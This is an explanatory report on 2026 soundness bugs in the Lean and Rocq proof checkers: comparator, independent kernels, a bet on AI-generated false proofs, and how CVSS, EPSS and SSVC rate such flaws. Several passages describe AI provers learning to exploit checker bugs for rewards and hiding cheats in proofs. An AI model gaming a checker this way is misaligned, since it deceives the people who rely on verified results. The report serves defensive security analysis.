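| Possible soundness issue that does not affect comparator users | 1 | A further check related to the fix for Hulin's bug |
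| Other fixes and hardening | 6 | Two fixes for mistakes not known to be soundness bugs; four sets of extra checks |

An honest user would be very unlikely to trigger any of the five confirmed soundness bugs, because doing so takes a metaprogram. Rocq's bug list might have labeled all five "unlikely to be activated by chance". The Lean developers instead asked whether a bug could "survive the export format", meaning that it still did harm when a clean kernel read the proof as plain data. Two of the bugs were more urgent than the other three by that test.

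This is close to Rute's May 2025 proposal that a bug's priority should depend on whether the recommended tool gave a wrong verdict. Unlike his proposal, the developers' labels set no deadline for a repair. Hulin's bug is in the less urgent group but still got its own release within the month. The labels are more useful to adopters, who can tell from them whether to update at once.

An adopter has to apply these priorities with care. "Does not affect comparator users" applies only to people who run comparator. A company that trains a model against a faster check inside the Lean process could be exposed to all five bugs. Anyone who ran an up-to-date nanoda alongside comparator was protected even from the two bugs in the urgent group. After July the developers made nanoda the default on comparator.live, the online version of the tool, and began tracking its updates daily.

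On 20 August, the security company VulnCheck published a separate record for the Collatz bug, titled *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026).

### Should the kernel be smaller?

Some people in the discussion wanted Lean to remove or restrict metaprogramming so that nobody could express the attack. De Moura calls this misguided. Lean's design treats everything outside the kernel as untrusted, so soundness cannot depend on untrusted code never building a bad definition. An attacker could also bypass the front end by writing the compiled files directly or altering the program's memory. The kernel has to reject bad input by itself, in its own process.

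Two days after the fix, Isabelle's creator, Lawrence Paulson, objected to the design of Lean's kernel. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) argues that a proof assistant does not need to store proofs. In Paulson's tradition, which goes back to Robin Milner in the 1970s, the programming language guarantees that only the kernel's few rules can produce a theorem. Lean keeps the whole proof as data so that another program can recheck it, but Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past the kernel. He compares storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and says that this backup also failed in July.

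Paulson also complains that systems with stored proofs tend to build complicated features, such as recursive data types, into the kernel. Isabelle's developers derived these features from a few basic axioms, which he describes as laborious work. The derivations lie outside the kernel, so a mistake in them cannot produce a contradiction. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle to anyone who cares most about soundness.

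The August list partly supports his view. At least two of the five soundness bugs involve data types nested inside other data types, the kind of feature he would keep out of the kernel. The module-system flaw and Hulin's bug have other causes, and a smaller kernel would not necessarily have prevented them.

The spare-car argument is weaker. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further mistakes Selsam had found. Someone who has to judge a stranger's proof mainly needs a bad proof to be rejected, even if, as Paulson could fairly answer, the AI search discovered the mistakes and nanoda did not. The stored proof also makes comparator possible, since the proof is what leaves the sandbox after the untrusted code has run. De Moura considers this separation a main advantage of the design, and it is most useful when the author is hostile. For work among colleagues,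 where nobody needs a sandbox, Paulson's preference for a very small kernel is easier to accept.

Lean's developers have since taken some steps toward his position. Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels, and Breitner has started building lean-inductive-models, a tool that translates Lean's data types into simpler constructions for checking.

### Two flaws outside the kernel

Earlier, in April, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attack on lean-zip, the AI-written compression library that de Moura had presented in February as a model for verified software. The blogger, kirancodes, removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code had been proved correct and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers in parallel, feeding the library odd inputs and watching for crashes. After about 19 hours and nearly 106 million runs,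 it had found no memory errors in the verified code.

It did find two bugs elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no proofs, could run out of memory and crash. The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs to run. The runtime sometimes reserved far too little memory for the data it was about to read. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this flaw, and a fix was still pending when the blogger wrote.

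The theorem about lean-zip remained true despite the April bug, and nobody used the bug to prove anything false. The theorem describes the program as written in Lean, and the compiled program behaves that way only if the compiler and runtime work correctly. The bug therefore weakened the broader belief that verified software is safe to run on hostile input.

In September a different runtime flaw did lead to a false proof. Lean's official kernel runs on the same runtime as other Lean programs, and Selsam found that a memory-management counter in that runtime could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use the overflow to construct a proof of falsehood. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected. A project that ranks flaws by component could easily file a memory error in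 the runtime as a reliability problem, but if the official kernel is the only check on a proof, such an error could cause a false proof to be accepted.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes another kind of flaw, which the company found while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The flaw involved a function that extracts part of a text string. Lean has a logical definition of this function for use in proofs and a compiled version for speed, and the two gave different answers on certain extreme inputs. Using both answers in one proof produced a contradiction, which let the company "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor showed its blue check marks. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the flaw.

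Trail of Bits said at the outset that this was not a kernel soundness bug. The proof relies on a shortcut, trusting compiled code, that appears in the theorem's list of axioms. Comparator rules out this shortcut, so its users were never at risk. The flaw was a risk to people who looked only at the check marks or had decided that the shortcut was harmless. Accepting a proof that uses the shortcut means trusting that every compiled function it uses matches its logical definition, and one function in this proof did not.

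A contributor opened a fix for the memory error in the function about 90 minutes after the report, and the team merged it within roughly three hours. The disagreement between the two versions, which made the false proof possible, took five days to fix. In the 4.34.0 notes, the developers listed both fixes under performance and robustness, well below the kernel soundness fixes at the top. That matches how they had sorted the August bugs, and it seems right for comparator users, but an adopter who allows compiled evaluation would have reason to rank the flaw much higher.

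### Later flaws and stronger checks

The counter overflow was one of three routes to a proof of falsehood that the developers closed in Lean 4.34.0 on 14 September. Selsam reported all three, using OpenAI's internal models. The developers wrote in the release notes that the flaws matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for projects that only compile their own code. So the same bug can be urgent for a company judging AI-written proofs but nearly irrelevant to a mathematician working alone.

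For one of the flaws, an OpenAI agent produced two exploits from the report, and both nanoda and lean-inductive-models caught them. The remaining flaw weakens the case for relying on a second checker, because nanoda also accepted the bogus proof. This time, getting a bogus proof past both the kernel and nanoda did not require combining two unrelated bugs. Lean4lean, which had shared the kernel's mistake in July, is believed not to have had this one. An adopter who chose a single extra checker based on the Collatz episode would have picked nanoda, and it would have accepted the bogus proof in September.

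Some of the remaining risk comes from code the Lean project did not write. Lean 4.34.0 requires a newer release of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on very large numbers, because bugs in earlier GMP releases can make Lean produce unsound results in corner cases.

On 15 October de Moura announced a command in Lean 4.35.0 that exports a project and rechecks it inside a sandbox. In its strictest mode it also runs nanoda, lean4lean and two newer kernels, con-leche and con-ron. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could undermine con-leche despite its consistency proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's and Rust's compilers and runtimes are very unlikely to share the same error. The strict mode also runs a copy of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory instead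 of returning a wrong answer, the sort of failure behind the September runtime bug.

These checks remove much, but not all, of the shared ancestry that had let one mistake appear in two kernels. Con-ron deliberately copies con-leche's algorithm, and the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. The largest developments are too long for any person to read, and De Moura says that the present way of running external kernels does not scale to them either. One already exceeds 50 million lines, and he says that people have proposed libraries of more than a billion.

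### A bet on the next false proof

Von Hippel and a colleague, Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, have bet $256 on whether all this will be enough. Von Hippel wins if, within a year of their announcement, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to discover even though two or more experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss the proof. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the theorem statement. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

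The Collatz disproof would not have won von Hippel the bet because, by his own account, anyone who reviewed it, Claude included, could find the cheat. He expects later cheats to be better hidden. AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and he thinks this training will teach the models to cheat. His background in security also makes him doubt that people will catch every flaw. He points to attacks that exploit the physics of a memory chip, which nobody would find by reading a proof assistant's source code.

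Although Thomas is betting against this, he expects more soundness bugs and expects models to exploit them. He is betting that investigators will expose the exploits afterwards. Lean's metaprogramming lets experts inspect a suspect proof in many ways, and another check tends to expose a trick that gets past the kernel. For example, when someone writes the malformed Collatz definition back out as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. An expert could automate that test and run it on every definition in a project. Investigators can also safely load the exported proof, which is inert data, into a fresh copy of Lean.

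He adds that code that interferes with Lean has to use distinctive features, which a text search can often find. This works well for a small proof, but Thomas admits he worries about a trick hidden in an enormous one, since models can easily produce a hundred million lines. Automated inspection would help, but someone has to think of the right inspection within two days.

His case is weakest on false or misleading theorem statements, which he says he treated only lightly. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The paper's version replaces the requirement that the primes add up exactly with a subtraction that stops at zero, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20.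 By December the online comparator was running six kernel checks, and all six correctly accepted the proof, because the statement was true even though it wasn't Goldbach's conjecture.

Karazoupis built the error on purpose and told his readers where it was, so the experiment is weak evidence of how long experts would take to find a similar one. They would probably find it within two days in work on a famous conjecture with a short statement, but it might easily go unnoticed for longer in a long specification of a company's software, full of definitions that only its own engineers know.

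Von Hippel and Thomas agree that a win for von Hippel would reveal a serious case of model misalignment and an urgent need to harden Lean. Lean would need hardening if the flaw were in Lean. Misalignment is less certain because the terms require only that an AI generated the proof. A person could ask the AI for a false proof, or plant a known bug, much as Kumar did.

The bet also covers only proofs that experts examine. Xena noted on 12 November that nobody had yet systematically run the basic tests on the Lean code that came with OpenAI's 722 papers. A false proof in that collection could go undetected for months without either man owing anything.

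## What a CVSS score says about a broken proof checker

Lean's developers ranked the kernel flaws of 2026 by whether comparator stopped attacks that used them. Many organisations will never read that ranking and instead run scanners that look up each installed program in public vulnerability records and send an alert when a flaw's CVSS score passes a threshold. Several Lean and Rocq flaws now have CVSS scores, but the scores hardly distinguish one flaw from another.

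FIRST, a non-profit that supports security response teams, owns CVSS. An analyst scores a flaw by picking a value for each attribute on a fixed list, and a published method converts these values, called a vector, into a number. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or more as Critical. Public records usually give only the base score, which is meant to apply to all users at all times. An organisation can adjust it with environmental metrics, which describe how it uses the software. Analysts have scored flaws in proof assistants under both version 3.1 and version 4.0, which FIRST released in November 2023.

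### The arithmetic of version 3.1

Five days after Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug, a security researcher sent an advisory about it to a public mailing list. The advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), describes the bug with a vector of eight values and gives a reason for each. The weights in the last column come from FIRST.

| Attribute | Value | Brossard's reason | Weight |
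|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV): how close the attacker has to get | Local | The victim has to build or check the malicious project on their own machine | 0.55 |
| Attack Complexity (AC): obstacles outside the attacker's control | Low | The demonstration works every time | 0.77 |
| Privileges Required (PR): access the attacker needs beforehand | None | Anyone can publish Lean code | 0.85 |
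| User Interaction (UI): whether someone else has to act | Required | The victim has to build or check the project | 0.62 |
| Scope (S): whether the harm crosses a security boundary | Changed | Other systems rely on Lean's proofs | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C): loss of secrets | None | The bug reveals nothing | 0 |
| Integrity (I): corruption of information | High | An attacker can prove any statement | 0.56 |
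| Availability (A): loss of service | None | Nothing stops working | 0 |

The formula adds a measure of how easily an attacker can use the flaw to a measure of the harm:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 1.835.
- Impact sub-score (ISS) = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A) = 1 − 1 × 0.44 × 1 = 0.56.
- Impact, with Scope Changed, = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 3.993.
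- Base score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability) ≈ 6.294.

FIRST's formula rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 6.3, which is Medium. With Scope Unchanged, Impact is 6.42 × ISS, or about 3.595, and the factor of 1.08 does not apply. Impact and Exploitability sum to 5.430, which rounds up to 5.5. Under either formula, the score cannot exceed 10, and a flaw with no impact scores 0.

Brossard printed 7.1 (High) beside this vector. He may have scored the flaw as if no user had to act, since changing User Interaction to None gives 7.1. The error moves the bug up a severity level, but readers can easily catch it because FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector with it.

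FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into the four severity levels, then worked with the accountancy firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those ratings. The constants have no meaning beyond that fit. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination of values it considered High may score as little as 6.6. A gap of a few tenths between two flaws therefore means very little.

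FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw, so they rate Attack Complexity as Low whenever an attack works reliably, however much skill it took to discover. Rocq's risk line instead rates how likely an honest user is to hit the bug by accident. Under CVSS, an obscure bug that no honest user would meet in twenty years can score the same as one that turns up in ordinary work. The base score also does not rise when AI gets better at finding soundness bugs, because analysts already assume the attacker knows about them. A change in how people use the checker can affect the score only if the analyst takes the new use into account.

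### Does a false proof harm other systems?

The difference between 5.5 and 6.3 comes from Scope. FIRST defines a security authority as a mechanism, such as an operating system or a sandbox, that controls who may use which resources. Scope is Changed if a flaw in a component under one authority can affect resources under another.

Brossard argued that this applies to Lean because systems that rely on its proofs inherit its mistakes. Government schemes for certifying security products require formal verification at their highest levels. If a supplier had used Lean to meet that requirement, nobody could rely on the proofs until someone rechecked them with a repaired kernel. Brossard compared the bug to a software supply chain attack, in which one corrupted component compromises every product built with it.

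Some examples in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* count against his argument. If a flaw crashes a web server, Scope stays Unchanged, because the harm to the people who wanted the website is secondary. Scope also stays Unchanged when a malicious document lets an attacker damage other files through a simple PDF reader. A mathematician who opens a stranger's proof in Lean is in much the same position as someone who opens a stranger's PDF. The proof may also mislead the mathematician's readers, but that effect is secondary.

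Another of FIRST's examples supports him. A flaw in a firewall or an authentication manager changes Scope if it harms the separately controlled systems that depend on that component for protection. A proof checker does a similar job when a company runs AI-written code only after the checker has accepted a proof about it. So either value of Scope is defensible, depending on what the checker's verdict controls. An analyst who writes one base score for all of Lean's users has to choose between them.

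Version 4.0 replaces Scope with two sets of ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, one for the vulnerable system and one for any "subsequent systems" affected. VulnCheck used this version for the Collatz bug and agreed with Brossard on the attack vector, attack complexity and privileges required. Version 4.0 also adds Attack Requirements, which covers conditions in the victim's setup that an attack depends on, and VulnCheck found none. It rated user interaction Passive, meaning the victim only has to do something ordinary, such as build a project. VulnCheck recorded a High loss of integrity in Lean itself and no effect anywhere else, for a score of 6.8.

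The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) shows the same vector in its *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*. NVD had not added its own score when it last modified that record, on 21 August.

Yet VulnCheck seems to have sided with Brossard on a Rocq bug that lets someone prove a falsehood. The bug is in the check that recursive definitions eventually stop. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability tracking service, attributes two scores for it to VulnCheck: 6.8 under version 4.0, with no effect on subsequent systems, and 6.3 under version 3.1. TridentStack's *CVE-2026-72703* gives the 3.1 vector, which is identical to Brossard's, including Scope Changed. TridentStack's *CVE-2026-72705* gives the same vector for another Rocq bug.

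One of these vectors records harm beyond the checker and the other records none, but they may still be consistent, because FIRST redrew some system boundaries in version 4.0. In version 3.1, a program that breaks out of its assigned privilege level on a processor changes Scope. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) treats the same attack as harm to the processor, which is the vulnerable system. But FIRST gives no such example for proof checkers, and VulnCheck's advisories don't explain the vectors, so a reader cannot tell whether the company changed its mind about downstream harm or filled in the two forms differently.

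FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, also includes a rule that analysts treat two systems as one if one serves only the other. If a company built a checker solely for its own training pipeline, the two would count as one system, and a corrupted training run would not count as harm to a subsequent system. The analyst would record it as loss of integrity in the vulnerable system, where VulnCheck's vector already has the highest value. The rule sensibly avoids double counting, but it has the odd result that a company can depend completely on a checker and still record no downstream harm.

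### Three flaws, one score

The loss of detail is plainest in three flaws that VulnCheck scored under version 4.0:

- The Collatz bug, which comparator did not stop.
- Hulin's Lean bug, which comparator did stop.
- A Rocq bug in which the command that lists a theorem's assumptions fails to report that someone had turned off a safety check. Coqchk rejects the resulting file.

All three have the same vector and score 6.8. NVD's *CVE-2026-72711 Detail* shows the score for Hulin's bug. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 before 4.32.2 Kernel Accepts Opaque Declaration* credits Hulin but lists 4.32.2 as the first fixed release, while Lean's notes put his fix in 4.32.1. The discrepancy makes little practical difference because 4.32.1 still had the Collatz bug.

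The identical scores follow from FIRST's rules. If an attack works only in a certain configuration, the analyst must assume that the victim uses that configuration. The score for Hulin's bug therefore assumes a user without comparator, and the score for the Rocq bug assumes a user who never runs coqchk. Both users exist, and a base score that ignored them would be misleading. But the rule leaves out the information that the Lean developers used to decide which bugs were urgent. VulnCheck mentions coqchk in its description of the Rocq bug, but a scanner that compares 6.8 with a threshold will not use that description.

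Version 4.0's scoring method does not separate them either. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups and repeatedly asked experts which of two groups was more severe. It then ranked the groups from these comparisons using Elo, a method used to rank chess players from game results. The calculator looks up the score for a vector's group and subtracts a small amount based on the vector's place within the group.

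CVSS 4.0 groups vectors by their severity levels in six categories. VulnCheck's vector is at the most severe level for attack complexity, the middle level for how an attacker reaches the flaw and for direct harm, and the lowest for harm to subsequent systems. It is also at the most severe level for known exploitation and for the importance of the affected information, but only because VulnCheck left those attributes blank and version 4.0 assumes the worst. Recording a High loss of integrity in subsequent systems would move the vector up a level in that category and raise the score. The score can account for comparator or coqchk blocking the attack only through the environmental metrics, which an adopter has to supply.

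### Scoring the checker as a judge of AI output

FIRST says that whoever scores a software library has to guess how people use it and should assume the reasonable worst case. Each product that uses the library should have its own score. FIRST's example is a library that converts images. Programs could reasonably pass it images that strangers send over the internet, so the analyst should set Attack Vector to Network and state the assumption. For a product that converts only local files, Attack Vector would be Local. If a product never uses the faulty function, its score is 0.

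A kernel that checks proofs is comparable to the image library. Lean's leaderboard already accepts proofs from AI provers, and comparator.live lets people submit proofs online. The reasonable worst case in 2026 therefore seems to include an automated service that takes proofs from an AI system and acts on the kernel's verdict without human review. That would have seemed far-fetched in 2023. FIRST defines "reasonable" partly by what well-informed people consider ordinary or usual, so a base score that is supposed to be constant over time can go out of date when people's habits change.

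One objection to scoring Lean this way is that most people use it as a complete program and do not build its kernel into a service. Another is that FIRST excludes unreasonable configurations, such as those a vendor says nobody should use, and Lean's developers recommend comparator for untrusted proofs. But recommending one setup does not forbid the others, and this second objection does not apply to the Collatz bug, which worked even against comparator.

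The table below gives illustrative CVSS 3.1 scores for the Collatz bug, recalculated for several kinds of user. These scores don't appear in any vulnerability record. Each row starts from Brossard's vector and changes only the attributes listed. The last two columns show how much the score depends on the dispute over Scope.

| Illustrative use of Lean | Changed attributes | Scope Changed | Scope Unchanged |
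|---|---|---|---|
| Brossard's vector as it stands | None | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| A hobbyist whose results nobody else uses | Integrity requirement Low | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| An engineer starts each check, and the company relies on the verdict | Integrity requirement High | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| An automated service saves proofs and passes them to a separate checker | User Interaction None | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| The same service, where a false verdict would be catastrophic | User Interaction None, integrity requirement High | 9.2 | 8.0 |
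| An automated service whose checker receives proofs from the network itself | Attack Vector Network, User Interaction None | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| The same service, where a false verdict would be catastrophic | Attack Vector Network, User Interaction None, integrity requirement High | 10.0 | 9.3 |

The integrity requirement is an environmental metric that records how much an organisation depends on accurate information. Setting it to High multiplies the integrity weight by 1.5, from 0.56 to 0.84. The formula gives about 10.6 for the bottom row, which the cap reduces to 10.0.

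FIRST reserves High for cases where a loss is likely to have a catastrophic effect on the organisation or the people connected with it. In its guide, FIRST recommends High for firewalls and data used directly for health decisions, and at least Medium for data used for business or risk decisions. A checker that a company uses to decide whether to deploy cryptographic code should therefore be rated High. That rating is too high for a checker used only in a small experimental training run that the company can repeat, even if a soundness bug would ruin the run.

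The rows for automated services come in pairs because FIRST distinguishes between programs that receive malicious data themselves and programs that get it from another component. A flaw in a browser's own code has a Network attack vector, while a flaw in an office program that opens a malicious document saved by the browser is Local. Most services would probably save an AI's proof and hand it to Lean, so the Local scores of 7.1 or 9.2 follow this rule better than the Network scores of 8.6 or 10.0. However, the image library example supports the Network scores, since FIRST scores that library as Network even though another program receives the images. An analyst could therefore defend either choice for a proof service, and experienced analysts often disagree about Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope even for common types of flaw.

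An adopter can also lower a score. A company that runs comparator on every proof could set the integrity impact of Hulin's bug to None, which brings its score to 0. A company that runs coqchk could do the same for the Rocq bug in the list of assumptions. Running comparator alone would not justify that change for the Collatz bug. Three flaws with the same base score of 6.8 can therefore end up at opposite ends of the scale for the same company, which is much closer to how Lean's developers ranked them.

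Version 4.0 gives adopters less room to raise a score. An integrity requirement left blank counts as Medium in version 3.1 but as High in version 4.0. VulnCheck's score of 6.8 therefore already reflects the assumption that false information would be catastrophic, and changing the requirement can only lower the score. To raise it, adopters have to record a different attack route or harm to subsequent systems. For those systems, FIRST also lets adopters record a danger to human life, a severity level that is not available in base scores.

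Reassessing the score is therefore up to the adopter. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the vendor's base score as a starting point for users to refine. That is a sensible division of labour, because VulnCheck cannot know whether a given company runs comparator. It fails when a company starts using a mathematician's tool as a check on AI but keeps relying on the original score.

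### curl's refusal to issue scores

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program and library for internet transfers with more than twenty billion installations. In *NVD makes up vulnerability severity levels*, Stenberg (2023) complained that CVSS leaves out how common the affected platform and configuration are, and that two people who know the product may still score the same bug differently. He thinks CVSS might work for someone who knows exactly how a product is used, but the curl team cannot know that for its users. Instead of issuing CVSS scores, the team uses its knowledge of the code to rate each flaw as low, medium, high or critical.

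Flaws in curl get scores anyway. heise's *Vulnerability assessment* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now adds most of the scores missing from CVE records, after NVD built up a large backlog. *CVSS is dead to us* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a flaw that the curl team had rated low because it required an unusual set of circumstances. CISA scored it 9.1, which is Critical, and security websites reported a critical bug in curl. Stenberg spent part of a Sunday asking CISA to lower the score to 5.3, which he had managed to get from the calculator. Within ninety minutes, CISA changed it to 3.4 without explanation.

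An expert team's judgement is the better guide to how urgent a flaw in its own code is, and Lean's notes on comparator are a good example. But the curl case shows the risk for a proof assistant project that publishes only such notes. If the project issues no score, someone with less knowledge may add one, and scanners will use it. Stenberg mentions people whose contracts require them to deal with scanner alerts within a fixed number of days. FIRST cites a similar rule in the payment card industry, where merchants must show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. The Lean bug would fail that standard whether it scored 5.5, 6.8 or 10.0.

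The case for a common scale is strongest for an organisation that runs hundreds of programs from different suppliers. It cannot compare curl's "low" with Rocq's "unlikely to be activated by chance", because each project chose its own words with its own users in mind. To produce a CVSS vector, the analyst must at least answer the same questions about every product. The vector also makes disagreements visible, because it gives critics much more to check than a one-word rating does. Anyone can see, for example, that Brossard's number does not match his vector, or that VulnCheck recorded no downstream harm from the Collatz bug.

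Stenberg and FIRST disagree less than the title of his post suggests. He concludes that every user or distributor should set its own score, or perhaps several, for its own uses, and FIRST created environmental metrics for much the same purpose. Stenberg doubts that revising CVSS will help, because he thinks one number is too limited and the people who rely on it seldom look beyond it. For proof checkers, he is probably right that one number is too limited, but the vector is worth keeping because an adopter who disagrees with one value can change it and see how the score changes.

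### Predicting exploitation

CVSS rates how severe an attack would be, but not how likely it is. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, EPSS uses machine learning on about 1,400 signals and updates its estimates daily. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, published by Empirical Security, which helped build EPSS, announced a fifth version for June 2026 with a 23% improvement over the previous model.

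In late August, TridentStack listed an EPSS estimate of 0.12% for the bug in Rocq's check on recursive definitions, which was higher than the estimates for only 2% of all scored vulnerabilities. In November, OffSeq listed 0.1%. OffSeq found public code that demonstrates the bug but no report of anyone using it in an attack, and advised users to upgrade "when convenient". At 0.12% a month, the chance of exploitation over a year would be about 1.4%.

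That estimate is sensible for an ordinary IT department. Criminals who want money or passwords gain little from a false theorem, and few companies run Rocq on servers that outsiders can reach. An analyst with a thousand flaws to fix should probably fix this one among the last.

An EPSS estimate is a poor guide for someone who trains an AI prover, because EPSS learns from attacks that people have observed and recorded. If a model learns to exploit a soundness bug during training that runs entirely on one company's machines, no internet sensor detects the exploit and no outside victim reports it. The company's staff may mistake the higher success rate for progress. Even if they discover the cause, they may treat it as a faulty reward and never report an attack. The exploit that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned became known because Lean users noticed it in the model's proofs.

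EPSS estimates the probability that anyone, anywhere, will be seen exploiting a flaw in the next month. A company training a model needs to know how likely its own system is to hit the flaw at least once during the whole training run, and past attacks on other people's computers provide almost no information about that.

EPSS has known weaknesses even for ordinary attacks. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, proposes an additional measure partly because some EPSS values are known to be inaccurate. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* acknowledges that "no observed activity" in the company's own monitoring means only that the company did not see any. An adopter could cover part of the gap by searching its training logs for proofs that one checker accepts and another rejects, but EPSS scores would not reflect the results unless the adopter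 shared them.

### A decision in place of a score

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute introduced a different method in 2019, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which produces a decision instead of a number. It has separate decision trees for the people who write a fix, those who install it and those who coordinate between them. Someone who installs fixes answers four questions: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the affected system is, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how badly a successful attack would hurt people or the organisation's work. The answers lead to one of four decisions, from deferring the fix to applying it immediately.

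For the Collatz bug, a mathematician who checks only her own proofs would answer that public exploit code exists, but that her system is barely exposed and the harm would be slight. She could reasonably wait for her next routine update. A company whose service accepts proofs from an AI would also answer that exploit code is public, but its checker is exposed to whatever the model sends, the model can submit proofs automatically, and a false verdict could put faulty software into use. These answers lead towards an urgent fix. For Hulin's bug, the same company could answer that comparator keeps submitted proofs from reaching the flaw, and wait.

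SSVC suits proof checkers better than a single base score because it lets different users reach different decisions about the same vulnerability. CVSS 4.0 includes two attributes that SSVC also uses: whether an attacker can automate the attack and how much the attacker would gain from a single success. FIRST made them optional and gave them no effect on the score, so an analyst could record that one false proof would corrupt a central proof service and the score would still be 6.8.

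SSVC's weak point here is its question about exploitation. Public reports will usually suggest that nobody has attacked a proof assistant, for the same reasons that keep EPSS estimates low. But SSVC lets each organisation use what it knows, so a company that catches its own model using a flaw can answer that exploitation is under way without waiting for an outside report. For that to happen, the people who run the training have to tell the security staff, and both groups have to regard a model that collects rewards for false proofs as exploiting a vulnerability.

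## Which bugs maintainers rule out as security issues, and who does the work

CVSS, EPSS and SSVC all start with a bug that someone has already accepted as a vulnerability. Maintainers reject many reports before that point, and some publish a list of what they will reject. The curl disclosure policy has such a list under the heading "Not security issues", with nineteen categories by late November 2026.

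In most entries, the curl team rules out a kind of bug and explains why. A small memory leak doesn't count because any program that runs for months already has to cope with growing memory use. Transfers that never end don't count either, since connections often stall without an attack and applications need a way to end them. If a malicious server can crash curl but do nothing worse, the team will probably call it an ordinary bug, because such a server could cause similar trouble by stalling or sending huge amounts of data. The team still fixes these bugs, but without a CVE or a security advisory.

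Some exclusions are debatable. A large leak may count as a security issue, as may a small one that exposes secrets. These exceptions follow from the reasons for the exclusions, which no longer hold once an application can't be expected to cope with the bug.

### Whom each project trusts

Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, mostly on servers. Node.js' *Security* says that the program does not trust data from the network or the contents of files it opens, but does trust the operating system and all the code it is asked to run, including every package a developer has downloaded. A malicious package that steals the user's files has therefore not exploited a vulnerability in Node.js. A memory leak must meet ten conditions to count as a vulnerability, one of which is that routine restarts would not contain it.

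Django, a framework for building websites in Python, publishes short example programs that its security team would reject as evidence of a vulnerability. One passes a visitor's email address to a mail function without checking it, which the team considers the website developer's mistake. The team also rejects demonstrations that feed more than 100 kilobytes to Django's page templates. It answers reports about unchecked input with a stock reply that quotes the relevant rule.

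Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* rules out attacks by anyone who can log in as the user or run software with the user's privileges. Such a person can read the user's data and replace the browser, and no application can defend against that. Microsoft Edge's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* begins with the same kind of attack. People often report these attacks to Microsoft in hope of a reward but don't get one.

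Lean's developers reasoned similarly when they said a malicious metaprogram could already attack more directly than through a kernel bug. In each case, the maintainers assume something about the tool's environment. The last column below gives invented examples of uses that would undercut that assumption.

| Project | What it rules out | Assumption | A use that would undercut it |
|---|---|---|---|
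| curl | Most crashes caused by a malicious server | The application recovers from crashes | A safety check that lets an action through when the program behind it crashes |
| Node.js | Harm done by code that Node.js was asked to run | The user trusts that code | An AI agent writes the code and nobody reviews it |
| Django | Attacks that need unusual options to a management command | A developer chooses the options | An agent chooses them after reading a stranger's message |
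| Chromium | Attacks by software running with the user's privileges | That software already controls the account | A sandbox confines the software but lets it reach the browser |

### Scanners that apply the list

In May 2026 the software developer Andrew Nesbitt ran a couple of AI-assisted scanners over curl's source code and noticed that they applied the project's policy, which then had sixteen categories. They found real bugs, checked them against the policy and classified a whole group of them as ordinary defects. For example, a scanner reproduced a crash that occurred only if someone gave curl a hostile configuration, noted that the policy excluded it and did not pursue it further. Nesbitt had less noise to sort through than in comparable runs on projects without a written policy.

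He values the reasons given for each category. A scanner can apply a reason to cases the maintainers never thought of, but it can do little with a general statement that denial of service is out of scope. He would add a category for software that behaves differently from its documentation. This is a security issue only if the documentation promised a protection that people relied on. By that test, Rocq's failure to list every assumption behind a theorem becomes a security issue once someone uses the list to decide whether to accept a stranger's proof.

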